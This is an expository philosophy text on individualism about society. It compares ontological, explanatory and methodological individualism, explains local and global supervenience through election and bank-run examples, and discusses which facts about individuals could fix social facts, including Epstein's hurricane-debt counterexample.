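# Individualism About Society: Supervenience Formulations and Pettit's Two Distinctions

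## What can it mean to say that society is nothing but individuals?

Individualism about society is the view that social life is in some sense nothing beyond individual people and their relations to one another. Individualists usually accept that banks, armies and parliaments exist, but they hold that a world with all the same people doing the same things would already contain them. Holists think this view leaves something out, though they disagree among themselves about what.

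Much of the trouble comes from the words "in some sense". Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is short of money. A few thousand customers withdraw their savings on the same morning, and by the afternoon the bank has run out of cash and shuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* includes a bank run like this among its examples of social events that one might explain by what individuals did. An individualist can make three different claims about the run.

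Saying that society is nothing but individuals can mean that facts about individuals fix all the social facts. This view is called ontological individualism (ontology is the study of what there is). For example, what every customer of a bank believed, who withdrew how much, what the tellers and managers did, and who owed what to whom together settle whether the bank failed. The view would be true or false even if nobody ever tried to explain a bank failure.

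Explanatory individualism is a claim about what a good explanation must contain. The individualist holds that one can fully explain the bank's failure by citing only people and their relations. For example, each customer expected the others to withdraw, and had good reason to get to the counter first. An explanatory holist answers that some good explanations must cite social properties, such as the country's lack of deposit insurance or the state of its banking system.

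Methodological individualism is the advice that researchers should look for explanations of social events, such as a bank failure, in terms of individuals. This advice may be more useful for some inquiries than for others.

### How the claims come apart

The ontological claim does not entail the other two, because the facts that settle whether something happened may not explain it well. A complete list of several thousand withdrawals may settle that this bank failed on this day, and still be a poor answer to someone who wants to know why uninsured banks fail more often than insured ones. Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, uses the term "ontological fallacy" for inferring how one must explain society from what it is made of.

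Van Bouwel's main example is J. W. N. Watkins, the student of Karl Popper who did most to defend methodological individualism in the 1950s. In 1952, Watkins observed that people create social phenomena; for example, there is no such thing as a price that nobody has charged. From this "truism", as he called it, he inferred that a social scientist can go on looking for explanations until he has reduced the phenomenon to psychological terms. Later that year, he withdrew the claim that the truism entails methodological individualism, but maintained that it supports the method. Van Bouwel finds the same inference in 2011, in the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere, who says that social life exists only through the actors who live it and "consequently" that one must explain social facts by their actions. This inference needs the further premise that the parts of a thing always explain it best, and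 people who make the inference seldom argue for that premise. Van Bouwel allows that ontology can bear on what a particular theory or model may explain, but he objects to settling the matter in advance for every social science at once.

The explanatory claim does not establish the rule either. Watkins distinguished "rock-bottom" explanations, which deduce a social phenomenon from statements about individuals, from "half-way" ones, such as an account of inflation in terms of full employment. He did not think half-way explanations false or meaningless. The sociologist Lars Udehn points out, in a passage discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, that being able to explain something in terms of individuals does not show that one should. A half-way explanation may give a regulator all the understanding she needs to decide how much cash banks must hold.

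One can also adopt the rule for reasons that do not depend on what fixes the social facts. Max Weber adopted it because of the kind of understanding he wanted from sociology. We can understand an action by seeing the motive behind it, but we cannot understand a movement of prices that way, so a sociology that aims at this kind of understanding has to work through what individual people do. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who brought the term "methodological individualism" into English, used it for a still more modest purpose. According to Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, Schumpeter meant the term to distinguish pure economic theory from other kinds of inquiry, and he rejected as untenable the doctrine that all social phenomena resolve into the decisions of individuals.

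Explanatory individualism comes in several strengths, depending on how one reads "fully". Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, describes a strict version on which only properties of individuals explain anything. Critics usually attack this version, but he doubts that many individualists hold it. On a milder version, "the public lost confidence in the bank" can explain the failure, but only as a placeholder for the individualist explanation that ought to replace it. On the mildest version, the sentence is a legitimate explanation as long as it has microfoundations, meaning an acceptable account of what the individuals involved were doing. Someone who holds only this version disagrees fairly little with a moderate holist, who may welcome microfoundations but doubts that every explanation needs them.

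The term "methodological individualism" is used inconsistently. *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* (Epstein, 2014) opens by using it for two theses, one explanatory and one ontological, but the chapter as published (Epstein, 2014) uses it only for the explanatory thesis. Hodgson reviews definitions from economists and philosophers and concludes that the term has no single accepted meaning. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, traces a controversy of several decades largely to the disputants' different theories of knowledge. Keeping "methodological individualism" for the rule, and giving the other two claims their own names, removes at least the verbal part of the confusion.

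### Truisms and identities

Slogans like "society consists of people" were meant to say what individualists believe about the make-up of society. The sociologist Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, showed how little such slogans achieve. He begins with a short list of them: a society is made up of people, and so is a group, while an institution is made up of people together with the rules they follow and the roles they fill. Lukes gives the collection the deliberately pompous title "Truistic Social Atomism", and says that its members are true simply in virtue of what the words mean. A holist can accept every one of them. They cannot be what the argument is about. (It is worth noticing that by the time Lukes gets to institutions, the truism already needs something besides people.)

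Epstein also objects to the verb "consists of". A promissory note might consist of paper and ink, of its wording, or of the promise its issuer made, and it is unclear which of these relations the individualist has in mind. The verb also fits objects much better than facts. A bank may loosely consist of people, but it is hardly grammatical to say that the bank's *having failed* consists of them, and the individualist needs to account for that failure.

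A more definite proposal was that a group just is its members. The abstract of Epstein's earlier article *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) describes ontological individualism as starting out as the claim that groups are identical with sets of individuals or with their properties. The version about sets is too strong. When a bank hires a new teller, it remains the same bank, but its employees now form a different set. Two committees can also have the same five members, even though only one can set salaries and the members can dissolve one while keeping the other. The single set of five people cannot be identical with both committees. Someone could accept all this and still think that what people do, say and believe settles every fact about either committee, so an individualist does not need the identity claim.

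Lukes denies that statements about society can be translated into statements about individuals. He quotes the philosopher Ian Jarvie's remark that "army" is merely a plural of "soldier", so that one could restate anything said about the army as a series of statements about soldiers. Lukes agrees that statements about armies are true only because certain statements about soldiers are true, but he denies that the two mean the same. He adds that we can speak of soldiers only because we can speak of armies. If he is right about that, an individualist who appeals to facts about soldiers may already be presupposing facts about armies.

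Lukes says that people confuse five doctrines, including translation and the truism, with methodological individualism, which he defines as a prescription to accept only explanations stated wholly in terms of facts about individuals. Watkins's best-known statement of the principle, from 1957, shows how the confusion happens. Watkins first calls individual people "the ultimate constituents of the social world" and a few lines later sets out what a rock-bottom explanation requires. Lukes remarks that the opening claim is only a refined form of the truism.

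Another of the five doctrines, held by some individualists, is that there can be no sociological laws. A single counterexample would refute it, and Lukes thinks counterexamples are easy to find. Other individualists have held yet another of the five, that society exists for the good of individuals. This may be a political ideal or a claim about how well institutions such as markets serve people, but neither has any logical connection with how to explain a bank run.

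The remaining doctrine is that only individuals are real, and Lukes considers several readings of it. If it means that only individuals are observable, it is false, because we can observe a court's procedure but not a person's intentions. If it means that individuals are easier to understand, it is also false, because a court's procedure can be easier to understand than a criminal's motives. If it means that social phenomena are fictions, then every statement about them is either false or neither true nor false, which Lukes calls absurd. The only reading he finds that amounts to methodological individualism is that only facts about individuals explain anything, which is a claim about explanation rather than about what is real.

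Lukes's list of readings omits the claim that facts about individuals *fix* the social facts. He comes close to it in his remark about armies and soldiers, but he does not treat it as a thesis that an individualist might want to defend for its own sake. Later philosophers did, and so the ontological claim survived, although his paper had seemed to leave it without content.

Lukes has since softened his position. In *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, a conversation with Bulle and Di Iorio, who defend the doctrine, he grants that neither Weber nor the economist Carl Menger, whom many count as founders of the approach, wanted to exclude social vocabulary from explanations. He also sees considerable value in the demand for microfoundations. These concessions mean that his 1968 attack applies to fewer people, but they do not affect the complaint that distinct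 claims had shared one name.

### Possible worlds and supervenience

To state the ontological claim without "consists of", philosophers borrowed an idea from elsewhere in philosophy, which takes three terms to explain. A *property* is a feature that a thing can have or lack, such as weighing two kilos or being insolvent. A *fact*, here, is something's having a property or several things' standing in a relation, for example that the bank is insolvent or that Anna lent Susan ten pounds. A *possible world* is a complete way that things could have been. The actual world is one of these. In another, nobody starts the rumour and the bank opens as usual the next day. Possible worlds are a device for being exact about "can" and "cannot", and nobody has to think of them as places. To say that something cannot happen is to say that it happens in no possible world.

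A-facts *supervene* on B-facts when there can be no difference in the A-facts without some difference in the B-facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because these properties supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Authorship and market price do not supervene on those properties alone. El Greco did not paint the copy, and it would sell for much less at Sotheby's. These differences depend on facts beyond the canvas, about who painted it and what buyers know and want.

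The word "cannot" excludes coincidences. If every forgery in the world happened to hang in a gilt frame, no supervenience claim would follow. The "cannot" also comes in different strengths. A law of nature ties the electrical conductivity of metals to their thermal conductivity, so metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but they might in a world with different laws. People who agree that one set of facts supervenes on another can still disagree about whether the connection holds in every possible world or only in those that share our laws.

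Supervenience need not run in both directions. The encyclopedia's entry on holism gives the example of a football club that supervenes on a group of people with certain beliefs and relations. The club cannot become a golf club unless those people's beliefs or relations change, but many of these can change while it remains a football club. Similarly, the bank could have failed with different customers at the front of the queue. This is called multiple realization, which means that many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property.

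Ontological individualism can now be stated more clearly as the claim that if two possible worlds are alike in all the facts about individuals, they are also alike in all social facts, including whether the bank failed. Epstein quotes an early version from the philosopher Harold Kincaid, who wrote in 1986 that once all the relevant facts about individuals "are set, then so too are all the facts about social entities". This formulation covers facts, which "consists of" could not. It does not identify the bank with its staff, and accepting it does not require translating talk of banks into talk of tellers or knowing which particular facts about people determine the social facts. Unlike the truism, it can reasonably be denied, and Epstein denies it in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, though he reports there that almost everyone else accepts it and that the real controversy has been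 over explanation.

This modest formulation delivers less than some individualists hoped for. Supervenience is a pattern of variation in which social facts cannot differ unless facts about individuals differ too. Epstein compares it to an X-ray or an MRI scan, because it is a way of finding out whether the social is built out of the individual, but is not itself the relation of being built. It implies nothing about explanation, so a holist about explanation can accept it, and whether it would allow social science to be reduced to claims about individuals is a further dispute. It also matters a great deal whether the comparison is made bank by bank or between whole worlds. The forged El Greco already suggests why, since its price depended on people who were nowhere near the canvas.

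Watkins contrasted the view that human beings are "the only moving agents in history" with a holism of superhuman agents and factors, and he thought there was no third option. On Ylikoski's reading, he feared a kind of historical law that would override what people themselves decide to do. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit separates the question of whether social laws override people's agency, as ordinary psychology describes it, from the question of whether a person depends on interaction with others for the very capacity to think. Both questions differ from what fixes the failure of a bank, what explains it, and where a researcher ought to look.

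## In what sense could facts about individuals fix the social facts?

Ontological individualism holds that social facts supervene on facts about individuals. This claim is much more plausible if we compare whole possible worlds than if we compare people one at a time, in which case it is easily refuted.

### Comparing one thing with another

Local supervenience compares things. Let A be a set of social properties, such as holding an office, and let B be a set of individualistic properties, such as having a certain belief or raising an arm. Two things are *B-alike* when they have exactly the same B-properties, and *A-alike* when they have exactly the same A-properties. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished a weak and a strong form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines in roughly this way:

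- A *weakly* supervenes on B if, for every possible world *w* and any things *x* and *y* in *w*, whenever *x* and *y* are B-alike they are also A-alike.
- A *strongly* supervenes on B if, for any possible worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂, any thing *x* in *w*₁ and any thing *y* in *w*₂, whenever *x* and *y* are B-alike they are also A-alike.

The strong form bans more, because it also compares things in different worlds. For example, two people in the same world who have made exactly the same assertions must be alike in whether they have ever asserted anything true. Two people in different worlds can make the same assertions and differ in this, since what is true in one world may be false in the other. (The encyclopedia calls both forms "individual supervenience", but an individual in that sense can be a canvas or a bank as easily as a person.)

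A small election is enough to refute both forms for social properties. A club of five people chooses its chair by secret ballot. Ann and Ben are the candidates, and under the club's rule whoever has more votes when the ballot box closes is chair from that moment. Here is how each member votes in two possible worlds:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Ed | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | for Ann | for Ben | for Ann | for Ann | for Ben | Ann, 3 to 2 |
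| World 2 | for Ann | for Ben | for Ann | for Ben | for Ben | Ben, 3 to 2 |

When the box closes, before anyone has counted, Ann has the same body, memories and hopes in both worlds, and she has done the same things. Only Dev has acted differently, and he has told nobody. Ann is therefore the same in herself in both worlds, but she is chair only in World 1, so strong local supervenience fails. The weak form also fails if Ben happens to be Ann's exact double in mind and body, because World 1 by itself then contains two people who are alike in themselves, only one of whom is chair.

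Gregory Currie made this kind of argument in *Individualism and Global Supervenience* (1984), which Epstein credits with pointing out that local supervenience fails for social properties. Currie's example was being Prime Minister. In a passage reproduced in *Supervenience and the social* (2015), a post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog Understanding Society, Currie says that holding the office "is not just a matter of what I think and do", because it also depends on what others think and do. He concludes that his individual characteristics alone do not determine his social ones. An individualist can agree, since those other people are individuals too. The example refutes the idea that each person's social properties depend on that person alone. Currie therefore turned to a form of supervenience that considers all individuals together.

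An individualist might defend the local form by replying that Ann does differ between the two worlds, since she has received three votes in one and only two in the other. Having received three votes is an *extrinsic* property, meaning one that an exact duplicate of Ann could lack if her surroundings were different. If B may contain extrinsic properties, the counterexample fails. The encyclopedia reports a proof by Robert Stalnaker that strong local supervenience and a strong version of the global form coincide once B contains every property that can be logically constructed from those already in it. But Ann's properties then have to include such things as being a person in whose town some stranger once voted for somebody else. Philosophers dispute whether all these constructions are genuine properties. Even if they are, the local claim holds only because facts about everyone else now count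 as facts about Ann, and it is clearer to compare whole worlds directly.

### Comparing whole worlds

The global definition no longer mentions particular things:

- A *globally* supervenes on B if, for any possible worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂, whenever *w*₁ and *w*₂ have the same worldwide pattern of B-properties, they also have the same worldwide pattern of A-properties.

A pattern covers who has which properties and, if the base includes relations, who stands in which relation to whom. Worlds 1 and 2 do not violate global supervenience, because Dev's vote makes their individualistic patterns differ.

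Strong local supervenience entails global supervenience, but not vice versa, so an individualist who moves to the global form is retreating to a weaker claim. Brad Petrie tried to show in 1987 that the global claim is weaker by describing two worlds that violate the local claim but not the global one. Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, object that two worlds cannot establish a claim about all worlds, since another pair might violate it. They give a better example. They define a property M that a thing has just in case it has P and something has Q. If two worlds match in how P and Q are distributed, they must also match in M, so M globally supervenes on P and Q. But M does not strongly locally supervene on them, because a thing that has P but not Q will have M in a world where something else has Q and lack M in a world where nothing does.

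Being chair works in much the same way as M, since Ann is chair because she was a candidate and because of what certain other people did. Given the club's rule, any two worlds with the same candidates and the same votes must have the same chair. So one can prove the global claim for the five members. Nobody can prove it for society as a whole, because nobody can write down what it takes to have each social property. The case for the general claim has to rest on how hard it is to describe two worlds in which people's lives are exactly the same but some social fact differs.

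### Past votes and the force of "cannot"

If the individualistic base contained only facts about the present, two worlds could share that base and still differ in a social fact. Suppose Worlds 3 and 4 contain the same club a year after its ballot. In World 3, Dev voted for Ann, and she won by three votes to two. In World 4, Dev voted for Ben, who therefore had three votes, but Ed misread a ballot paper and announced that Ann had won. Dev has since forgotten how he voted. All five people now believe, seem to remember and do exactly the same things in both worlds, and everyone treats Ann as the chair. By the club's rule, however, Ben is the chair in World 4, although he does not know it.

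Ann is the *duly elected* chair in World 3 but not in World 4, and that is a social fact even if being accepted by everybody is enough to hold some offices, however the votes fell. Similarly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a piece of paper is a US dollar depends on who printed it and where, so even a perfect copy is counterfeit. The base therefore has to include history. When Epstein applies global supervenience to society, he takes the worldwide distribution of individualistic properties to be "present and historical". On that reading, the base includes Dev's vote a year ago, so Worlds 3 and 4 are no longer a counterexample.

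A historical base also helps the individualist account for rules. Little observes that the same pitches, hits and catches could produce a different baseball result in a world where a tie went to the defending team instead of the runner. Likewise, Ann's three votes would not have made her chair if the club had required four. The individualist can say that the rules differ only because people at some time adopted or accepted different ones. A base limited to what the players did during the game, or what the members did on the day of the ballot, would leave out these facts about how the rules were adopted or accepted.

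The claim has *nomological* necessity if "any possible worlds" covers only worlds that share our laws of nature, and *metaphysical* necessity if it covers all possible worlds. A parallel dispute about minds shows why individualists need the metaphysical kind. According to the encyclopedia, even a Cartesian dualist, who thinks the mind is a separate substance from the body, can accept that mental facts supervene on physical facts as a matter of natural law. Similarly, a sociologist could believe that a law of nature attaches a group spirit to every crowd of a certain size. On this view, no two worlds with our laws could have the same people in the same crowds but different spirits, so the nomological claim would hold. Yet the spirits would still be something in addition to the people, which is what individualists deny. Individualists therefore have to say that no two possible worlds, even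 worlds with other laws, contain the same individual lives but different social facts.

### Covariation without dependence

Global supervenience does not match social properties with individualistic ones. Epstein regards this as an advantage, since an individualist can hold the general claim without working out which individualistic properties correspond to being President or having cashed a cheque.

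Paull and Sider prove that if A globally supervenes on B, any statement about the distribution of A-properties is true in exactly the same possible worlds as some statement about the distribution of B-properties. They sort the worlds into groups, so that all the worlds in a group have exactly the same pattern of B-properties. Given global supervenience, worlds in the same group also have the same pattern of A-properties, so any statement about the distribution of A-properties is true throughout a group or false throughout it. To get the matching statement, they take the complete B-pattern of each group where the original statement is true, and state that one of these patterns holds. They note that Currie may have been aware of a similar result.

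In the club, with its rule held fixed and all five members voting, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of votes, and Ann wins in 16 of them. "Ann is chair" is therefore true exactly when one of those 16 patterns holds. A short description, "Ann has at least three votes", can replace this list. For "this country has a banking system", each entry in the corresponding list would be a complete history of what everyone ever thought and did. That list might be infinite, and global supervenience does not guarantee that any short description covers it. Whether such a list would reduce social science is a separate dispute, in which Kincaid has been a leading figure.

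Even where one can write out the list, it establishes only *covariation*, the pattern of joint variation that any supervenience claim states. People who say that individuals fix the social facts usually mean something stronger, for example that Ann is chair *because of* how the members voted. Covariation can run in both directions. The surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume, and its volume on its surface area, so supervenience cannot show which comes first, if either does. Covariation can also be trivial. Seven is prime in every possible world, so whether it is prime never varies between worlds where Dev voted the same way. That seven is prime therefore supervenes on Dev's vote, although the vote has nothing to do with it.

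Many philosophers now use the word *grounding* for the missing relation. One fact grounds another when the other holds in virtue of it. In Epstein's example, the facts that ground Obama's being President include that he was at least 35, won a majority in the Electoral College and took the oath. Other facts might covary with his being President without helping to make him President. (The Electoral College is itself a social body, so an individualist would also have to say what grounds the facts about it.) Unlike supervenience, grounding is usually taken to run in only one direction. But it connects particular facts, whereas ontological individualism is a claim about all social facts together. Epstein therefore thinks a better statement of individualism would keep the generality of global supervenience but replace covariation with grounding. Since philosophers are still working out how to do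 this, he accepts global supervenience as a reasonable formulation for now.

### Is global supervenience too weak?

Kim thought that global supervenience is too weak even as a claim about covariation. In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), which discusses whether the mental depends on the physical, he imagined a world that differs physically from ours only in the position of a single hydrogen atom in deep space. Global supervenience concerns only worlds that match exactly in their physical facts, so it allows this world to contain no minds at all. The same complaint applies to society. Suppose that a world differs from ours, as far as individuals are concerned, only in that a hermit sneezes one more time. Global supervenience does not seem to exclude the possibility that this world has no banks. Kim would say that if social facts really depended on individuals, one extra sneeze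 could not make the difference between having banks and having none.

Paull and Sider reply that the same argument would count against strong local supervenience, which Kim considered strong enough. Someone whose brain differed from George Bush's by one displaced atom would not match him physically, so strong supervenience alone does not rule out that this person has no mind. The objection would therefore apply to every form of supervenience.

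They also argue that Kim considered too few worlds. They rely on a principle of isolation: for any object in any possible world, there is another world in which an exact duplicate of that object exists alone. An "object" can be large and scattered, such as everything in the universe apart from the hermit. We can apply their argument to the banks by removing the hermit from both worlds. The remainders are alike in all the facts about individuals, but only one has banks. If the existence of banks depends only on what goes on inside the remainders, then by the principle of isolation there are two further worlds, each containing a duplicate of one remainder and nothing else. Those two worlds match exactly in the facts about individuals but differ in whether they have banks, which global supervenience forbids. So in that case, if global supervenience is true, the bankless world with the extra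 sneeze is impossible. If the existence of banks does depend on the hermit, then banking depends on individuals after all, though in a bizarre way.

For minds and distant atoms, Paull and Sider think it far more plausible that the imagined world is impossible. In social life, however, small differences sometimes have large effects. World 1 and World 2 differ in one vote and have different chairs, but this doesn't show that the chair is independent of the votes. A stricter relation, on which small individual differences could make only small social differences, would not hold in any close election.

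Kim also objected that global supervenience allows two organisms in the same world to be physically identical even though only one has a mind. Paull and Sider respond with the same dilemma. If being conscious is an intrinsic property, then by the principle of isolation such a case contradicts global supervenience. If it is extrinsic, it depends on the organism's surroundings. The social case is again easier than the mental one. Ann and her double Ben are intrinsically alike but only one of them is chair, and global supervenience needs to allow such cases.

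Paull and Sider's defence succeeds against the charge that global supervenience lets social facts vary independently of individual facts, but it does not show that individual facts ground the social facts they covary with. They claim only what Kim calls *functional* dependence, in which one set of facts determines another and may also be determined by it. They agree with Kim that no form of supervenience guarantees that one set of facts is prior to the other, so global supervenience shares this weakness with strong local supervenience.

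Global supervenience also has more than one version, because comparing two worlds' patterns requires pairing off their inhabitants, which can be done in different ways. Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, compares a world containing a red cube and a blue sphere with a world containing a blue cube and a red sphere. Pairing cube with cube matches the shapes but not the colours, and pairing red with red matches the colours but not the shapes. *Weak* global supervenience requires that if some pairing preserves the individualistic properties, then some pairing, possibly a different one, preserves the social properties. This is too weak for an individualist. A world with exactly the votes of World 1 would meet the requirement as long as the club had one chair, even if the chair were Ed, for whom nobody voted. *Intermediate* global supervenience requires a single pairing that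 preserves both. Leuenberger shows that this relation is not transitive, so it cannot be used to argue that if the social supervenes on the individual and the individual on the physical, then the social supervenes on the physical. *Strong* global supervenience requires that every pairing that preserves the individualistic properties also preserves the social ones. It is transitive, and it is the only version on which the individual facts settle who holds which office. Leuenberger thinks that none of the three quite fits what philosophers have meant by the term, and he finds the strong version too demanding.

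Part of his reason is a principle about global supervenience. He argues that if no two possible worlds share the same pattern of B-properties, everything ought to count as globally supervening on B, because no two matching worlds are left to differ in anything else. This creates a separate problem for individualists, since they could make the global claim trivially true by putting enough into the base. If living in a universe where Neptune has a certain number of moons counted as a property of each person, astronomical facts would supervene on facts about people, just as facts about banking would. If the base contains too little, such as only facts about the present, the claim is false. In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Epstein argues that no reasonable choice of base makes the claim both true and distinctively individualist, because some social facts depend on physical things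 that are not facts about people. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) rejects that objection.

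## Which facts count as facts about individuals?

Ontological individualism has no definite content until its defender specifies the individualistic base, the facts about individuals that, on this view, fix the social facts. The social facts don't have to be specified as exactly. Epstein draws a comparison with the mind. If we learn that beliefs, desires and pains all supervene on the state of the brain, we can be fairly confident that mental states in general do, even without a complete list of them. Similarly, if prices, elections, languages and crime rates all supervene on facts about individuals, that is good evidence that all social facts do, though a single exception would refute the thesis. But we can't check any of these cases without knowing which facts are in the base.

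A base that is too small does not fix some social facts, while one that includes every fact, even the number of Neptune's moons, makes the thesis trivial. Enlarging the base can also make the thesis circular, if the additions include the social facts that the base is supposed to fix. Epstein therefore wants individualists to choose their base for independent reasons before showing that the social facts supervene on it.

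### Attitudes and behaviour

A narrow base might include only people's attitudes, such as their beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a base is enough for some social facts. Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, gives the example of John, who is prejudiced against certain ethnic groups. If racism is simply prejudice of this kind, John's attitudes make him a racist, whether or not anyone recognises him as one.

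Attitudes alone do not settle who wins an election. Suppose that Dev means to vote for Ann, but his pen slips and he marks Ben's box without noticing. When the ballot closes, everyone's attitudes are the same as they would have been if he had marked Ann's, but Ben has the majority instead of Ann. So the base also has to include behaviour.

Whether this makes the thesis circular depends on how one describes the behaviour. In a passage that Guala quotes, Currie counts as individual facts that Smith wanted to vote and that he raised his arm. That Smith *voted* is a social fact, because raising an arm counts as voting only in a certain social setting. By this standard, the base can include "Dev made a cross next to Ben's name" but not "Dev voted for Ben". The individualist may be able to recover the setting from other facts in the base, such as the members' acceptance of the club's rule, but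 cannot assume it.

Many attitudes are about institutions, but including them in the base need not bring in the institutions themselves. A customer can believe that her bank is short of money even if the "bank" is only a swindler's shopfront. A more serious complication is that many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam, think that what a person believes depends partly on her surroundings. If they are right, even a base of attitudes includes some extrinsic properties.

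### Relations between people

Hodgson thinks it is crucial whether individualists mean individuals alone or also the relations between them. He proposes that every successful explanation of a social phenomenon includes such relations, and calls this a "folk theorem" because he argues for it without a formal proof. One apparent exception is general equilibrium theory, which economists use to work out the prices that balance supply and demand across a whole economy. Udehn cites it as an explanation in terms of individuals alone. Hodgson sides with the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that even this theory needs social elements. Traders need a language to communicate and enforceable rules to transfer property. Hodgson concludes that adding relations means adding social structure, and he doubts that the resulting view should still be called individualism.

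Hodgson's argument is mainly about explanation, but he draws the same distinction when he discusses what society consists of. On that question, Epstein replies that adding relations does not always add anything to the base. If Bob is six feet tall and Carol is five foot eight, Bob is four inches taller than Carol. A base that includes everyone's height already settles who is taller than whom. Epstein suggests that even the fact that Bob and Carol are playing a bargaining game against each other might supervene on the intrinsic properties of the two players or of the whole population. Hodgson also points out that people acquire their ways of thinking through socialization and education. But that concerns what caused Bob's present state of mind, which might still be intrinsic to him.

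Epstein's reply shows that Hodgson has not proved his point about the base, but some relations clearly do add something to individuals' intrinsic properties. The intrinsic properties of Bob and Carol, for example, do not determine how far apart they are. Bob can hold out a coin and Carol can close her hand in exactly the same way whether they are face to face or in different cities, but he can hand her the coin only if they are face to face. An individualist can safely include distance and physical contact in the base, because neither is a social relation. Employment and debt are harder to include because they are social relations. A debt is itself one of the things an individualist has to account for, even though it is natural to say that who owed what to whom helps determine whether a bank failed.

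Hodgson adds that someone who buys something from you also stands in a relation to a social structure, such as a monetary institution. He describes these structures as groups of interacting individuals with emergent properties, and does not think they exist apart from people. Epstein objects that saying a monetary system is only people interacting does little more than restate ontological individualism, so it cannot be a reason for choosing a base that includes relations to that system over one that leaves them out.

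### Social positions

Hodgson says that structures "possibly" include social positions, such as being a bank teller, a citizen or a chair. A base that includes positions easily determines many social facts, but the result is circular, because Ann's being chair certainly supervenes on a base that includes Ann's being chair. Lukes made a related point when he said that we can speak of soldiers only because we can speak of armies.

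The same problem arises in economics. Epstein (2014), in *Why Macroeconomics does not Supervene on Microeconomics*, asks whether microeconomic facts, roughly those about individual people and what they deal with, determine the facts about whole economies. Microeconomists often model households, firms and governments as single agents, and a model of global interest rates could treat nations the same way. If being an agent in a model were enough to make something microeconomic, the microeconomic facts would already include the macroeconomic ones, and the claim that macroeconomics supervenes on microeconomics would be trivial.

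Some critics think individuals are too social to serve as a base. Daniel Little defended ontological individualism for years, but in *Is ontological individualism still a viable social ontology* (2023) he says he is no longer entirely confident in it, because he also thinks people are "socially constituted". By this he means that individuals develop into actors through contact with their communities, a causal claim that an individualist can accept. It would be much more damaging if having a belief *consisted* partly in standing in some relation to a social institution. Then even a base of attitudes would be partly social, and if no one could separate the individual facts from the social ones, ontological individualism would be, as Epstein puts it, "no thesis at all". Epstein observes that people who call individuals socially constituted often leave it unclear whether they mean a causal claim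 or a claim of this second kind.

### Material surroundings

People need goods to trade and a medium such as air to talk, so Epstein suggests that a charitable reader should consider counting a person's possessions, and perhaps even the air between two speakers, as part of the base. Some individualists had already allowed for such things. In 1959, Watkins included people's "material resources and environment" along with the people themselves among the causes at work in history.

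In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Epstein argues that there is no good place to stop widening the base of facts about individuals. Even a base that includes people's local environments and practices leaves some social facts unfixed. A base wide enough to fix them all turns the thesis into physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts. Physicalism may well be true, but it gives individual people no special role, and a holist about society can accept it.

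In one of his simpler examples, there would be no cellists if there were no cellos, regardless of what Yo-Yo Ma and everyone else thought and did. In another, George W. Bush's victory in the 2000 presidential election depended on partly punched ballot cards in Florida that the tabulating machines did not count, and a hole in a card is not a property of any person. These examples show that a base including only people is too narrow. They are less effective against a base that also includes the things people handle, such as cellos and ballot cards. More distant facts make better counterexamples. On Understanding Society, Little mentions Epstein's case of someone who is an environmental criminal because of distant facts they did not know about when they acted.

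Epstein's paper on macroeconomics describes a remote fact of this kind in detail. He allows a generous base, made up of the intrinsic properties of individual people and of the human-sized objects in "close causal contact" with them. He explains this phrase by comparison with cells, without defining it exactly. The anatomy of the brain plausibly supervenes on facts about brain cells and the chemicals that pass between them, but the anatomy of the whole body does not supervene on facts about cells and their immediate surroundings, because too much of the body, including bone matrix and blood plasma, lies too far from any cell.

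He then imagines a small country where storms are common. The government's policy is to pay each household $10,000 for damage from an ordinary storm and $50,000 for damage from a hurricane of category 2 or above. In case A, an ordinary storm damages 1,000 households. In case B, a category 2 hurricane damages 1,000 households to exactly the same extent. Nothing that affects any individual differs between the two cases, but the government owes $10 million in case A and $50 million in case B.

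Epstein then follows the government's accounts, with interest at 4 per cent a year. At first, people in both cases believe the storm was ordinary.

| Year | What happens | Owed in case A ($m) | Owed in case B ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The storm hits | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | Both governments raise $10.4m in tax | 10.4 | 52.0 |
| 3 | Both governments pay out $10.8m | 0 | 43.3 |
| 4 | A committee reports what kind of storm it was | 0 | 45.0 |
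| 5 | The government in case B raises another $46.8m | 0 | 46.8 |
| 6 | The government in case B pays out $48.7m | 0 | 0 |

For the first three years, people in the two cases believe and do the same things, but their governments' debts differ. When the committee reports in case B, the accountants have to correct their earlier balance sheets. Epstein argues that the larger debt existed before anybody discovered the hurricane, because if economic facts had to be known in order to exist, nobody would ever need to correct an old balance sheet.

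Once the committee reports, people in the two cases believe and do different things, so the two complete histories differ in their facts about individuals. The strict counterexample to global supervenience is therefore the simpler version in which nobody ever finds out. The example includes the accounts to show that a debt nobody knows about can still matter.

An individualist could try adding the storm's wind speed to the base, but a hurricane's category depends on its strongest sustained winds, which may be blowing over empty sea. A government or an insurer can also make a payment depend on almost any physical event, so the base would have to include all such events. Epstein thinks many financial instruments already depend in this way on facts about the world at large. These extra facts are ordinary physical ones and involve no mysterious social spirit, but they are not about individuals.

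### Widening the base

Individualists can respond by enlarging the base or by reducing the number of social facts it has to fix. As recently as 2026, *Ontological Individualism Defended* defended individualism against the challenge from physical factors.

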